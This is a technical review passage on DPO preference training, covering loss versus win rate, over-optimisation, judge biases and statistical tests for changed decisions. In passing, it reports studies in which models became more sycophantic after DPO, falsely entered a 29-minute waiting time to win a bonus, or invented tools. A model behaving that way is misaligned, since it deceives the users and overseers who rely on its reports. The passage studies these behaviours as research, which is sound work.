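The loss does not determine how much probability a policy gives to answers outside the preference data. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if one policy minimises the DPO loss, so does any other that keeps the same ratios between the probabilities of the stored answers to each prompt, however it divides the remaining probability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example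 with three possible answers, the third of which has no label. One label ranks the first answer above the second, and another ranks them the other way round. If the reference model gives these two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest when the policy does too. It is equally low whether the policy gives each of them 50%, or gives each 0.1% and the third answer 99.8%.

Training can improve answers outside the preference pairs only because the model uses the same parameters to generate all its answers. Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair and found that an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more probable, while the probabilities of unrelated answers barely changed. After a step on a whole batch, however, many of the chosen answers had become less probable, which is another case of likelihood displacement.

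### Evidence that behaviour does change

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, measured large gains from training Tülu 3 8B SFT with DPO. The model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. They collected five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and trained Tülu to prefer the best to the worst. The table shows average scores over three runs.

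| Test | Before DPO | Open Assistant 2 pairs | UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 12.7 | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 76.8 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 74.3 | 72.3 | 77.4 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 46.8 | 48.4 | 62.2 |
| MMLU, knowledge of many subjects | 62.1 | 62.8 | 64.8 |

Nine of the ten scores rose. Part of this gain could come from imitation, since the chosen answers were the best of five and some came from other models.

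*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used the same starting model but took the chosen answers from weaker models, and imitation is a poor explanation for its results. With chosen answers from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K by 5.5 points, even though Llama is worse than Tülu on that test. With chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, the average score across all benchmarks was 0.4 points higher than that of the official Tülu 3 DPO model, whose training data relied on much stronger models. The proposed explanation is that the model learns from the difference in quality between two answers, so it can improve even when both are worse than its own.

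*Olmo 3* (2025) describes using this idea in a released model. Imitating some answers no longer helped the model, but those answers became useful again when the developers paired them with worse ones. The report presents DPO as a way to improve the model's abilities beyond what supervised fine-tuning can achieve.

The same stage also changed behaviour in an unwanted way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B agreed with users in order to please them. The rate of this sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and remained high after the reinforcement learning that followed. Pairs that contrasted a large model with a small one produced a higher rate than pairs judged by a GPT model.

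A training run can also converge and leave a model worse than before. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report that their first DPO run on an open 16-billion-parameter model converged, but the resulting model was less accurate on benchmarks than the fine-tuned model it started from. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to 6 of 64 specialised sub-networks. A load-balancing mechanism keeps adjusting the router so that no sub-network goes unused. The mechanism's settings suited earlier stages of training, and the learning rate in supervised fine-tuning had been more than a thousand times higher than in DPO.

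With load balancing on, the highest-ranked expert after DPO differed from the fine-tuned model's for 54% of tokens, compared with 5% with it off. With load balancing off, DPO also improved helpfulness and answer quality while preserving reasoning. The same recipe had not lowered accuracy in a dense model, which has no router. The drop in accuracy therefore probably came from load balancing rather than from the preference pairs, and it could not be seen in how the run converged.

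### Win rate and ranking accuracy during training

Chen and colleagues tracked win rate and ranking accuracy through a single pass of DPO training on Pythia 2.8B. At each checkpoint, the model wrote 500 answers to prompts from the training set, and GPT-4 judged them. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first. As the model's parameters moved further from their starting values, win rate began to fall while ranking accuracy kept improving modestly.

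Both the training loss and the test loss were still falling at that point, so this was not ordinary overfitting, in which the loss on new pairs rises. A developer who stopped at the lowest test loss would have trained past the point where the answers were best. With 500 answers, the standard error of a win rate is about two percentage points, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

The experiment in which Chen and colleagues scaled the reference margin fits this pattern, since ranking accuracy and win rate moved together only when the reference had a strong influence. With γ as the scaling factor, the loss was

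loss = −log σ(beta × (policy margin − γ × reference margin)).

Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the reference model. The table shows the effect of γ on two invented pairs at beta 0.1. The reference model favours the rejected answer by 50 nats in one pair and the chosen answer by 50 nats in the other.

| γ | Initial gradient weight, misranked pair | Initial gradient weight, correct pair | Loss at which the misranked pair becomes correct |
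|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.924 | 0.076 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0067 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.00005 |

A low γ makes rankings much easier to correct and focuses most of the early training on misranked pairs. At γ = 2, training instead starts by widening margins that are already positive.

Chen and colleagues conclude from both experiments that ranking accuracy is a good guide to the quality of generated answers only while the trained model is close to the reference model. But γ changes which pairs dominate training as well as how far the model moves from the reference, so the second experiment cannot show that distance alone makes ranking accuracy a poor guide.

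### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The pattern of improvement followed by decline is familiar from RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels and optimised against the proxy's scores. Because the proxy was an imperfect copy, optimising too far against it could lower the gold score, an effect called over-optimisation.

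Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same pattern in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with a hinge loss. They tried seven values of beta for each method and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. With weak KL constraints, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model declined soonest, and IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO or SLiC.

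The researchers fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reward:

R(d) = d × (A − B × log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and A and B are fitted constants. The slope is A − B × log d − B, so R peaks at log d = A/B − 1 and returns to zero at log d = A/B. If R stands for the gain over the starting model, the formula implies that the whole gain has gone once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. This precise prediction needs caution, because a simple quadratic in d fitted the data about equally well. The rise and fall do not depend on which curve is right.

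Neither the loss nor reward accuracy predicted which checkpoints would write better summaries. For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. For IPO the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Loss was also only weakly related to win rate, which may be partly because losses were compared at different betas. Reward accuracy does not have this problem, so its weak correlation with win rate is the stronger evidence.

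Likelihood displacement does not fully explain the decline either. Win rates rose at first as the chosen answers became less probable, and fell only after that probability had dropped much further. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues conclude that some fall in likelihood may be necessary for improvement under the usual procedure.

A later study, *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025), shows that developers who rely on stored pairs can choose very poor settings. Najafi and Fyshe compared DPO with their own method, MMPO, whose main term raises the probability of both answers but normally raises that of the chosen one more. They trained four models for five passes through the data at three values of beta, then measured each model's length-controlled win rate against its own starting point, so 50% means no change.

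| Model | DPO learning rate | DPO, best win rate | DPO, win rate at best general accuracy | MMPO, best win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.0005 | 16.3% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.00005 | 71.8% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0005 | 51.5% | 46.6% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00001 | 64.5% | 64.0% | 63.4% |

"Best general accuracy" refers to the checkpoint with the highest average on ten language tests. The 6.21% figure for the 135-million-parameter model comes from this checkpoint. Even the best DPO checkpoint for that model lost more than four-fifths of its comparisons with the model before training.

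More training often lowered the win rate. At beta 0.01, the 360M model's win rate fell from 71.8% after one pass to 53.2% after five, and the 1B model's fell from about 44.7% to 11.8%. Over the same five passes, MMPO's win rate on the 135M model, averaged over the three betas, rose from 47.7% to 67.3%. On the 1B model, however, MMPO's win rate reached between 62% and 67% within two passes, then fell to between 51% and 54%.

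DPO worked well on the 360M model, so these results do not show that it is unsuitable for small models. Najafi and Fyshe chose the learning rates by reward accuracy on held-out pairs. For the two models on which DPO did worst, this method selected the highest rate they tried, which was 10 times the rate for the 360M model and 50 times the rate for the 8B model. Reward accuracy also favoured beta 0.01 for every model, but the 1B model collapsed at that setting and ended at 51.4% with beta 0.05. Reward accuracy on held-out pairs therefore helped select settings under which the model wrote much worse answers.

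### Win rate as the target of training

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that these mismatches are to be expected because DPO does not optimise win rate. They set two conditions for a good measure of a model. First, when the model and its rival each have only one possible answer, the model's score should rise with the probability that people prefer its answer. Second, the measure should weight prompts and answers by how often they occur, so that an answer the model rarely writes counts for little. They prove that the only measures that meet both conditions are win rate and versions of it that first pass each preference probability through an increasing function.

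The DPO loss fails the second condition, as do ranking accuracy and reward accuracy on stored pairs. An invented example shows the consequences. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. Among raters, 75% prefer A to B, 75% prefer A to C and 75% prefer B to C. The dataset compares only A and B, with 75% of the labels favouring A, and beta is 1. The win rate is against the reference model, with ties split evenly.

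| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 50.0% | 0 |
| First trained policy | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.562 | 40.8% | 0.36 |
| Second trained policy | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.729 | 58.6% | 0.39 |

The first trained policy has the lowest possible loss, because its odds of A over B are exactly three to one, but it writes the worst answer, C, 80% of the time. The second has a higher loss than the untrained model but writes much better answers. Its loss is high because its odds of A over B are 14 to one, which overstates how strongly people prefer A.

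The first trained policy has a lower loss than the reference model, even though its answers are worse and it has moved away from the reference, so the regularisation in DPO does not explain the lower loss. Zhang and Ranganath prove that such cases exist. They also show that drawing new pairs from the policy throughout training would not fully solve the problem. The loss would then cover answers that the policy writes, but it would still measure how well the policy predicts judgements rather than how often its answers are preferred.

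Some methods directly optimise a form of win rate, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. RLHF is one of them if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. In theory, these methods should do better than DPO. To test this, Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets. They used the same judge model to label the pairs and measure win rates, so that a disagreement between labels and evaluation could not distort the results.

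RLHF fell well short of its theoretical win rate, and so did DPO with weak regularisation. Across 72 combinations of dataset, objective, beta and source of preference estimates, 19 of the direct methods' average win rates were below 50%, meaning the model had become worse than its starting point. Better information about preferences did not reliably help. On HH-RLHF with beta at 0.001, RLHF reached 70.5% with a learned reward model but 42.0% when the researchers used the judge itself.

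The main obstacle for the direct methods seems to be optimisation. Their win rate was more clearly associated with lower training loss than with any choice of objective or beta. This contrasts with DPO, probably because the direct methods compute their loss on answers the policy has just written. Zhang and Ranganath recommend running the direct methods with several random seeds and choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

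Their claim that win rate is the only measure that matters applies to what preference data alone can justify. A developer may also want answers to be true or safe even when most raters cannot tell whether they are. A model can then win more comparisons without meeting the developer's goal.

### Whether on-policy data narrows the gap

If the problem is that the policy rarely generates the stored answers, training it on its own answers should help. Developers already do this to some extent. For example, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the preference data for OLMo 2 included answers sampled from development versions of its 7B and 13B models.

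Kim and colleagues trained three models, starting from Tülu 3 8B SFT. They trained the first with DPO on UltraFeedback. For the second, they replaced the chosen answers with the best of several samples from Tülu 3 8B SFT, as scored by a reward model. They then sampled new chosen answers from the second model and trained it further to produce the third.

| Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Second model against first | 52.7% |
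| Third model against second | 52.1% |
| Third model against first | 58.6% |

Each step brought a small gain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, win rates of 52.7% and 52.1% should combine to about 55%, so the larger final figure probably reflects either noise or preferences that do not fit the model. The experiment also changed more than the source of the answers, because a reward model picked the new chosen answers for quality and the third model received an extra round of training.

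Pan and colleagues more carefully separated the quality of answers from their source. They mixed different shares of on-policy pairs into UltraFeedback data with either high-quality or low-quality chosen answers. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Quality of chosen answers | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
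| Low | 25.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |

On-policy data raised scores by almost 5 points when the chosen answers were good and by less than 2 when they were poor. Doubling its share brought no further gain. Improving the chosen answers made a larger difference than adding on-policy data at either level. GSM8K scores also rose slightly with on-policy data, but TruthfulQA scores fell by about 2 points when the chosen answers were good.

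In another test of DPO, the chosen answers stayed fixed and the current policy generated all the rejected ones during training. Pan and colleagues show that for a small beta, this version of DPO is approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The results agree with this, as DPO did only slightly better than plain fine-tuning on the same chosen answers. The win rates were 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, and 19.0% and 18.7% on Open Assistant 2.

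Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answer matters more than the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap roughly constant raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers constant raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which weak chosen answers worked as well as much stronger ones. In both studies, weak pairs could improve a model. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, pairs made from the two lowest-quality answers still doubled the win rate, from 12.7% to 25.8%. The results differ on how much it helps to use higher-quality chosen answers. The choice of tests may explain some of this difference, because the advantage of high-quality answers was largest on AlpacaEval 2, where a model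 judges the text, and was between 0.7 and 2.8 points on GSM8K. The delta-learning comparison averaged over many benchmarks, which would dilute an effect that appears mainly in judged conversation.

On-policy data is therefore only a partial remedy, as the fall in refusals in the safety experiment by Razin and colleagues also showed.

### What automated judges reward

Most of these win rates come from language models acting as judges. Chen and colleagues note that human judgement is the standard, but it is expensive and depends on who the raters are. They also note that many model judges fail to detect when an answer violates the instructions.

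The best-known bias in judges is a preference for long answers. If a judge multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.5, a model that writes longer answers of equal quality will win 60% of the time. This bias is especially troublesome in preference training because chosen answers in many datasets are longer than rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues describe earlier findings that DPO makes answers longer throughout training, even after the win rate has stopped improving.

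They also measured how much of the implicit reward for a model's own summaries length alone could predict. Length explained more of it in smaller models and in models held closer to the reference. They interpret this to mean that a policy with limited capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference, learns simple features of the data first. A small early gain in win rate may therefore be due more to length than a later gain is.

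However, length does not explain over-optimisation. When the researchers added a length penalty to the DPO objective, win rates still rose and then fell. The penalty improved the length-corrected win rate at some KL divergences, but DPO with the penalty did worse than ordinary DPO close to the reference model.

Correcting win rates for length can change which method appears better, as in Fan and colleagues' comparison of SimPO and DPO. But the correction covers only length, so a judge's preference for a confident tone or neat formatting can still affect the result.

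Using more than one judge helps if their biases differ. Najafi and Fyshe averaged the verdicts of GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which come from different companies. Their most extreme results are unlikely to be due to one judge's bias, since an average preference of 6.21% for the trained model means that neither judge chose it more than about 12% of the time.

Evaluation is less independent when the model that scores the answers also selects the training data. Kim and colleagues report that their second and third models wrote answers with higher reward scores, but the same reward model had picked the chosen answers for training. The rise shows that the policy learned to write answers that this reward model scores highly. The modest win rates are better evidence of whether people would prefer those answers too.

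The evidence that DPO improves answers includes both judges' assessments and a 5.5-point gain on GSM8K. GSM8K problems have known solutions, so a longer or more agreeable answer earns no extra credit.

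## How to test whether a model's decisions have changed

To find out whether training has changed a model's decisions, a developer has to define in advance what counts as a decision, then compare the model's decisions on the same cases before and after training. Comparing only total benchmark scores can miss changes in individual answers. If training corrects 50 answers and makes 50 others wrong, the score stays the same although 100 answers have changed.

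### What counts as a decision

The most useful definition depends on how people will use the model.

| Setting | Decision | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of answers | The candidate with the highest probability | Answers outside the set, and shifts that leave the top candidate in place |
| Free text without random sampling | The greedy output, which takes the most probable token at each step | What the model writes when it samples |
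| Harmful requests | Refusing or complying | Partial compliance, and how harmful the reply is |
| Agents | The tool or action the agent picks | Whether the agent uses the tool correctly and completes the task |

Suppose training raises an answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.20 while another answer stays at 0.60. The top choice stays the same, so the first two measures show no change. But the model now samples the less likely answer four times as often, and the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 samples rises from 64% to 99%. If that answer is dangerous, this is a serious change. If one of two possible answers instead rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the top choice reverses but the samples hardly change. Recording both the probabilities and the top choice makes it possible to detect both kinds of change.

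The greedy output can also differ from the most probable whole answer. A model might begin with "Yes" 55% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely explanations, and write only "No." the other 45% of the time. The greedy output starts with "Yes", although "No." is about eight times as probable as any single "Yes" answer.

A test of an agent should also let it act, because the role a prompt gives a model can change its decision. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, describes a hospital that earns a bonus if its average waiting time is below 30 minutes. When asked what an employee should do, Olmo 3 7B Instruct chose to report the true figure of 38 minutes. When the prompt cast the model as the employee, it entered a false figure of 29 minutes in 20 of 32 samples. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences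 to gaps of this kind. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tests what models do when they have authority to make purchases, and cites a finding that alignment from ordinary chat-based RLHF is not robust in unfamiliar settings.

Wills and colleagues use the term "preference decision" differently, for the sign of the relative margin, which is what reward accuracy counts.

### A test procedure

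A before-and-after test can follow six steps:

1. Before training, choose the prompts and candidate answers, and write down the rule that turns an output into a decision. Include held-out prompts, which will not appear in the training data, and several rewordings of each prompt.
2. Score every candidate under the starting model and sample a fixed number of free answers to each prompt. Do this twice, to measure how often decisions change without any training.
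3. Train the model several times with different random seeds, and check that the runs really differ.
4. Repeat the scoring and sampling with each trained model, keeping the software, hardware, prompt format and sampling settings the same.
5. For each prompt, record whether the decision stayed right, stayed wrong, became right or became wrong. Report training, held-out and reworded prompts separately.
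6. Run a control in which the decision should change, such as an instruction that orders the model to take the other action.

If training has several rounds, the starting model should remain the original one, because a baseline that moves can hide gradual change.

The repeat in step 2 is necessary because a model's answers can change without training. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions with identical settings. On 1.3% of the questions, the answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Different hardware or serving software raised this to 2.4–2.8%. Rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic cause these changes, which largely cancel out, so overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.14 percentage points.

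Repeated runs can differ far more on small sets of difficult items. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Opus 5, tested twice on 18 flawed items, rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18.

Rewording a prompt can itself change a model's decision. When Reblitz-Richardson paraphrased the scenarios, Olmo's greedy judgement changed to a different option 30% of the time. If a trained model decides differently on 30% of reworded prompts, a developer needs to know how often the starting model did so before attributing the difference to training.

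The control in step 6 shows whether the test could have detected a change. If even a direct instruction had no effect, a finding of no change would mean little. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, instructing the model to take the improper action raised the probability of that action by about 0.50 in Olmo 3 and 0.60 in Tülu 3.

### Counting flips in both directions

Suppose a model ranks 420 of 1,000 pairs correctly before training and 450 afterwards. The totals show a gain of 30, but 110 rankings have changed:

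| | Right after training | Wrong after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 380 | 40 | 420 |
| Wrong before training | 70 | 510 | 580 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the pairs that changed. If training had no overall effect on accuracy, a changed pair would be equally likely to have gone from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The test statistic is

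(corrected − newly wrong)² / (corrected + newly wrong) = (70 − 40)² / 110 = 900/110 ≈ 8.2.

A value this large would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.004). The gain is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 5 points.

An analysis that ignores the pairing could miss this result. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of pairs would raise the standard error of their difference from 1.0 to 2.2 points and give a p of about 0.18. Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a similar factor in typical comparisons of a model with its compressed version.

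In another invented run on the same pairs, the average loss falls by 86%, from 0.693 to 0.10, but 99% of the rankings stay the same. Only six pairs change from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, so ranking accuracy rises from 42.0% to 42.2%. The test statistic is 4/10, and p is about 0.53. The loss can fall this far with so few ranking changes when most of the pairs are strongly pessimistic.

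McNemar's test checks for a net change in accuracy, so it can miss changes that cancel out. If 200 of 1,000 pairs became right and another 200 became wrong, the statistic would be zero even though 40% of the rankings had flipped. The flip rate alone doesn't show how much accuracy changed. Kübler and colleagues tested two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in which about 9% of answers had changed between right and wrong. One had lost 0.8 points of accuracy and the other none. A useful report gives the number of flips in each direction and compares the overall flip rate with the rate from rerunning the model without training.

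The same statistics show how many pairs a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a net change at the usual 5% significance level, the number is roughly

7.8 × flip rate / (net change)².

If 11% of pairs flip, this gives about 960 pairs to detect a 3-point change and 8,600 to detect a 1-point change. Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. From a set of 12,032 questions, they removed 5,604 that a model had answered consistently in ten slightly randomised runs. The remaining questions still contained 86% to 89% of the flips in two compressed versions of the model. This shortcut is riskier for preference training, which may be intended to change answers that the starting model gives consistently.

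A small test often can't establish whether further training has improved a model's decisions. In *BanglishDepYT* (2026), further pretraining corrected a classifier's labels on 17 of 150 test comments and introduced errors on 9 others, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The improvement was stable across training seeds, which suggests that retraining would give a similar result on the same comments, but not that the gain would hold on new ones. Establishing that would take more test comments, however many seeds were run.

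McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent, but rewordings of one prompt are not. If training flips the decision on a prompt, it will probably flip several rewordings too, and the test would count each flip as separate evidence. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) has five pairs of runs per task, so it also reports how many whole tasks gained or lost. A preference test can likewise report how many whole prompts gained or lost.

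### How scoring rules create or hide flips

Training can leave two answers in the same order by log-probability but reverse their order by log-probability divided by length. In the invented example below, training makes a short answer more probable and leaves the probability of a long one unchanged.

| | Short answer, 10 tokens | Long answer, 20 tokens | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total before training | −12 | −20 | Short |
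| Total after training | −9 | −20 | Short |
| Per token before training | −1.2 | −1.0 | Long |
| Per token after training | −0.9 | −1.0 | Short |

Only the per-token score records a flip, not the total. The choice of score can greatly affect measured accuracy even without any training. In *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) tested 19 models on 1,444 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair following standard usage. Dividing by length raised average accuracy on forms of address from 15.3% to 32.3%, but lowered it from 77.3% to 64.9% on phrases modelled on Russian. A developer should choose one score before training and preferably report both, because a switch between them could look like an effect of training.

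Asking the model to choose between labelled options avoids the length problem, but the model may choose by position. Babarytskyi and colleagues also asked each of 19 models which sentence in a pair was correct, and presented every pair in both orders. Ten of the models chose the same sentence in both orders less than 5% of the time, so they were almost always answering by position. If training made such a model switch from always choosing A to always choosing B, a test with a fixed order would show every decision changing, even though the model had learned nothing about the sentences.

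The prompt format can reverse the direction of an effect. Chat models use a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins. Reblitz-Richardson tested Olmo 3 after fine-tuning but before DPO, on 310 scenarios with no incentive to misbehave. With the template, the model gave the improper option 0.033 more probability when acting than when judging, and without it, 0.019 less. Comparing a starting model without the template to a trained model with it would mix the effect of the template with the effect of training.

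Even when a problem has an exact answer, a model's score depends on how software extracts that answer from its response. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) scored answers to GSM8K mathematics problems in two ways. Strict scoring accepts a correct number only in the expected format, while flexible scoring also accepts it elsewhere in the response. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 Instruct models.

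| Model | Strict accuracy | Flexible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3B before preference training | 10.7% | 62.9% |
| 3B after DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| 7B after DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| 7B after SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

At 3 billion parameters, DPO raised accuracy by 6 points under strict scoring but lowered it by 20 under flexible scoring. At 7 billion, whether DPO or SimPO scores higher depends on the scoring rule. Strict scoring partly measures formatting, which may matter to software that reads the answers but is weak evidence of arithmetic ability.

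### A controlled comparison of DPO variants

Li also tested whether changing the preference loss changes a model's answers. The experiment compared 20 losses, including ordinary DPO, with five runs of each on Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. All runs used the same preference pairs, which came from the model's own solutions to GSM8K training problems. Li then scored greedy answers to the 1,319 test problems by exact match.

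Li compared each of the other 19 losses with DPO using a t-test, which weighs the difference between two averages against the variation between runs. With 19 comparisons at the usual threshold of 0.05, about one would appear significant by chance. Li therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0026. The table shows the most relevant results.

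| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO, in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | Below 0.0001 |

Training changed the answers. The starting model scored 31.2%, and the average score was higher after training with each of the 20 losses. After the correction, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it scored lower. ORPO and DPOP scored higher than DPO, but those differences were not significant after the correction.

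This does not show that the other losses are equivalent to DPO. Li estimates that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, but that is too optimistic. With five runs per loss, a standard deviation of about 2 points and the corrected threshold, the test would usually miss a true difference of 4 points.

A fault in the training code also weakens the comparison. The code never set a new seed for PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which determines the order of the training data, so every run used the default seed. As a result, 12 of the 20 loss functions had exactly the same final training loss in all five runs. Their accuracies still varied, and it is unclear why. For these loss functions, the reported spread may not reflect how much results would differ between independent training runs.

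Li corrected the fault and retrained the 1.5B model with five methods, using three seeds for each.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 53.9% to 55.2% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 52.0% to 52.5% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 48.9% to 53.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 48.2% to 49.6% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 36.9% to 41.1% |

SimPO's large deficit persisted in the reruns. Every IPO run also beat every DPO run, which suggests a modest advantage for IPO that the larger comparison could not confirm. The reruns did not include ORPO or DPOP, so the apparent gains from those two methods remain uncertain.

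SimPO's result may also depend on its settings, since Li used a beta of 0.1, far below the usual values for SimPO. The experiment therefore shows that this configuration did badly on a small model, not that SimPO is generally worse than DPO.

The training loss was again a poor guide to answer quality. SPPO's loss diverged to 84 and Cal-DPO's ended between 10 and 45, yet the models scored 52.6% and 52.2% respectively, slightly above the DPO average. Loss values are not comparable across different formulas, but even a diverging loss does not necessarily mean poor answers.

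### Fixed choices and free generation

Scoring fixed options takes less work than judging free answers, but it is useful only if the two agree. In Li's study, the 1.5B model averaged 59.3% on three fixed-choice tests of reasoning and common sense before training and 59.2% after DPO, while its score on GSM8K, which uses generated answers, rose by 18 points. The tasks were different and the training data came from GSM8K, so these results don't show that fixed-choice tests miss changes in behaviour. On MATH, a harder test that also uses generated answers, the scores of five training methods differed by only 0.5 points, compared with 19 points on GSM8K. The difference between the fixed-choice and GSM8K results may therefore be due more to the subject of the tests than to their format.

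Reblitz-Richardson compared log-probabilities with samples on the same scenarios. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, whether the improper option had a probability above 0.5 predicted the majority of 32 sampled choices in 95.5% of scenarios. The model had to reply with a single letter, so this is not evidence about longer answers. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, normally reasons before it answers. When it had to choose a letter without reasoning, its choice matched its own sampled answer only 69% of the time.

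The same study measured the effect of DPO across 586 scenarios with no incentive to misbehave. DPO added 0.011 in Olmo 3 and 0.017 in Tülu 3 to the gap between the improper option's probability when the model was acting and its probability when the model was judging. Both changes were statistically clear but amount to only one or two choices in a hundred. A test that recorded only the most likely option would probably have missed them.

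DPO can also change an agent's actions substantially. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied ReCall-7B, an agent that often invented tools or misused irrelevant ones. They used DPO to train it to admit when a necessary tool was missing. They also included pairs in which the right tool was available and the chosen answer used it, so that the agent wouldn't learn to refuse everything. The table shows how often the agent invented or misused a tool in tests with 296 requests each, and its reward on ordinary tool-use tasks.

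| Version | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The 34-point drop when no tool was available is about ten times its standard error, so it is not plausibly due to chance. The lower task reward shows why a test must include cases where the agent should use a tool, since an agent that never used one would otherwise score perfectly. Yin and colleagues report only overall rates, so it is unclear whether the agent began to mishandle some requests it had previously handled correctly.

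Overall scores can also hide the fact that a model makes the same decision every time. In *From Baselines to Preferences*, Arcan (2026) used preference training to sort interview transcripts into four mental-health categories. Balancing the categories in the training data raised DPO's best macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each category equal weight, from 0.247 to 0.349. KTO scored 0.120 with or without balancing. Its average recall, the share of each category that the model identified, averaged across the four, was exactly 0.25. A model that always gives one label would also average 0.25, because its recall is 1 for that category and 0 for the other three. KTO's precision and F1 scores fit this pattern too. Counting how often the model gave each label would show whether it always gave the same one.

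None of the studies cited here reports the loss, flips between fixed answers and an agent's actions for the same trained model. Chen and colleagues come closest for text, reporting the loss, ranking accuracy and win rate from a single run. Yuan and colleagues report ranking accuracy and win rate for the same DPO and HyPO models, but those models answered questions rather than acting as agents. It is therefore unknown how closely flips between fixed answers predict changes in an agent's actions.
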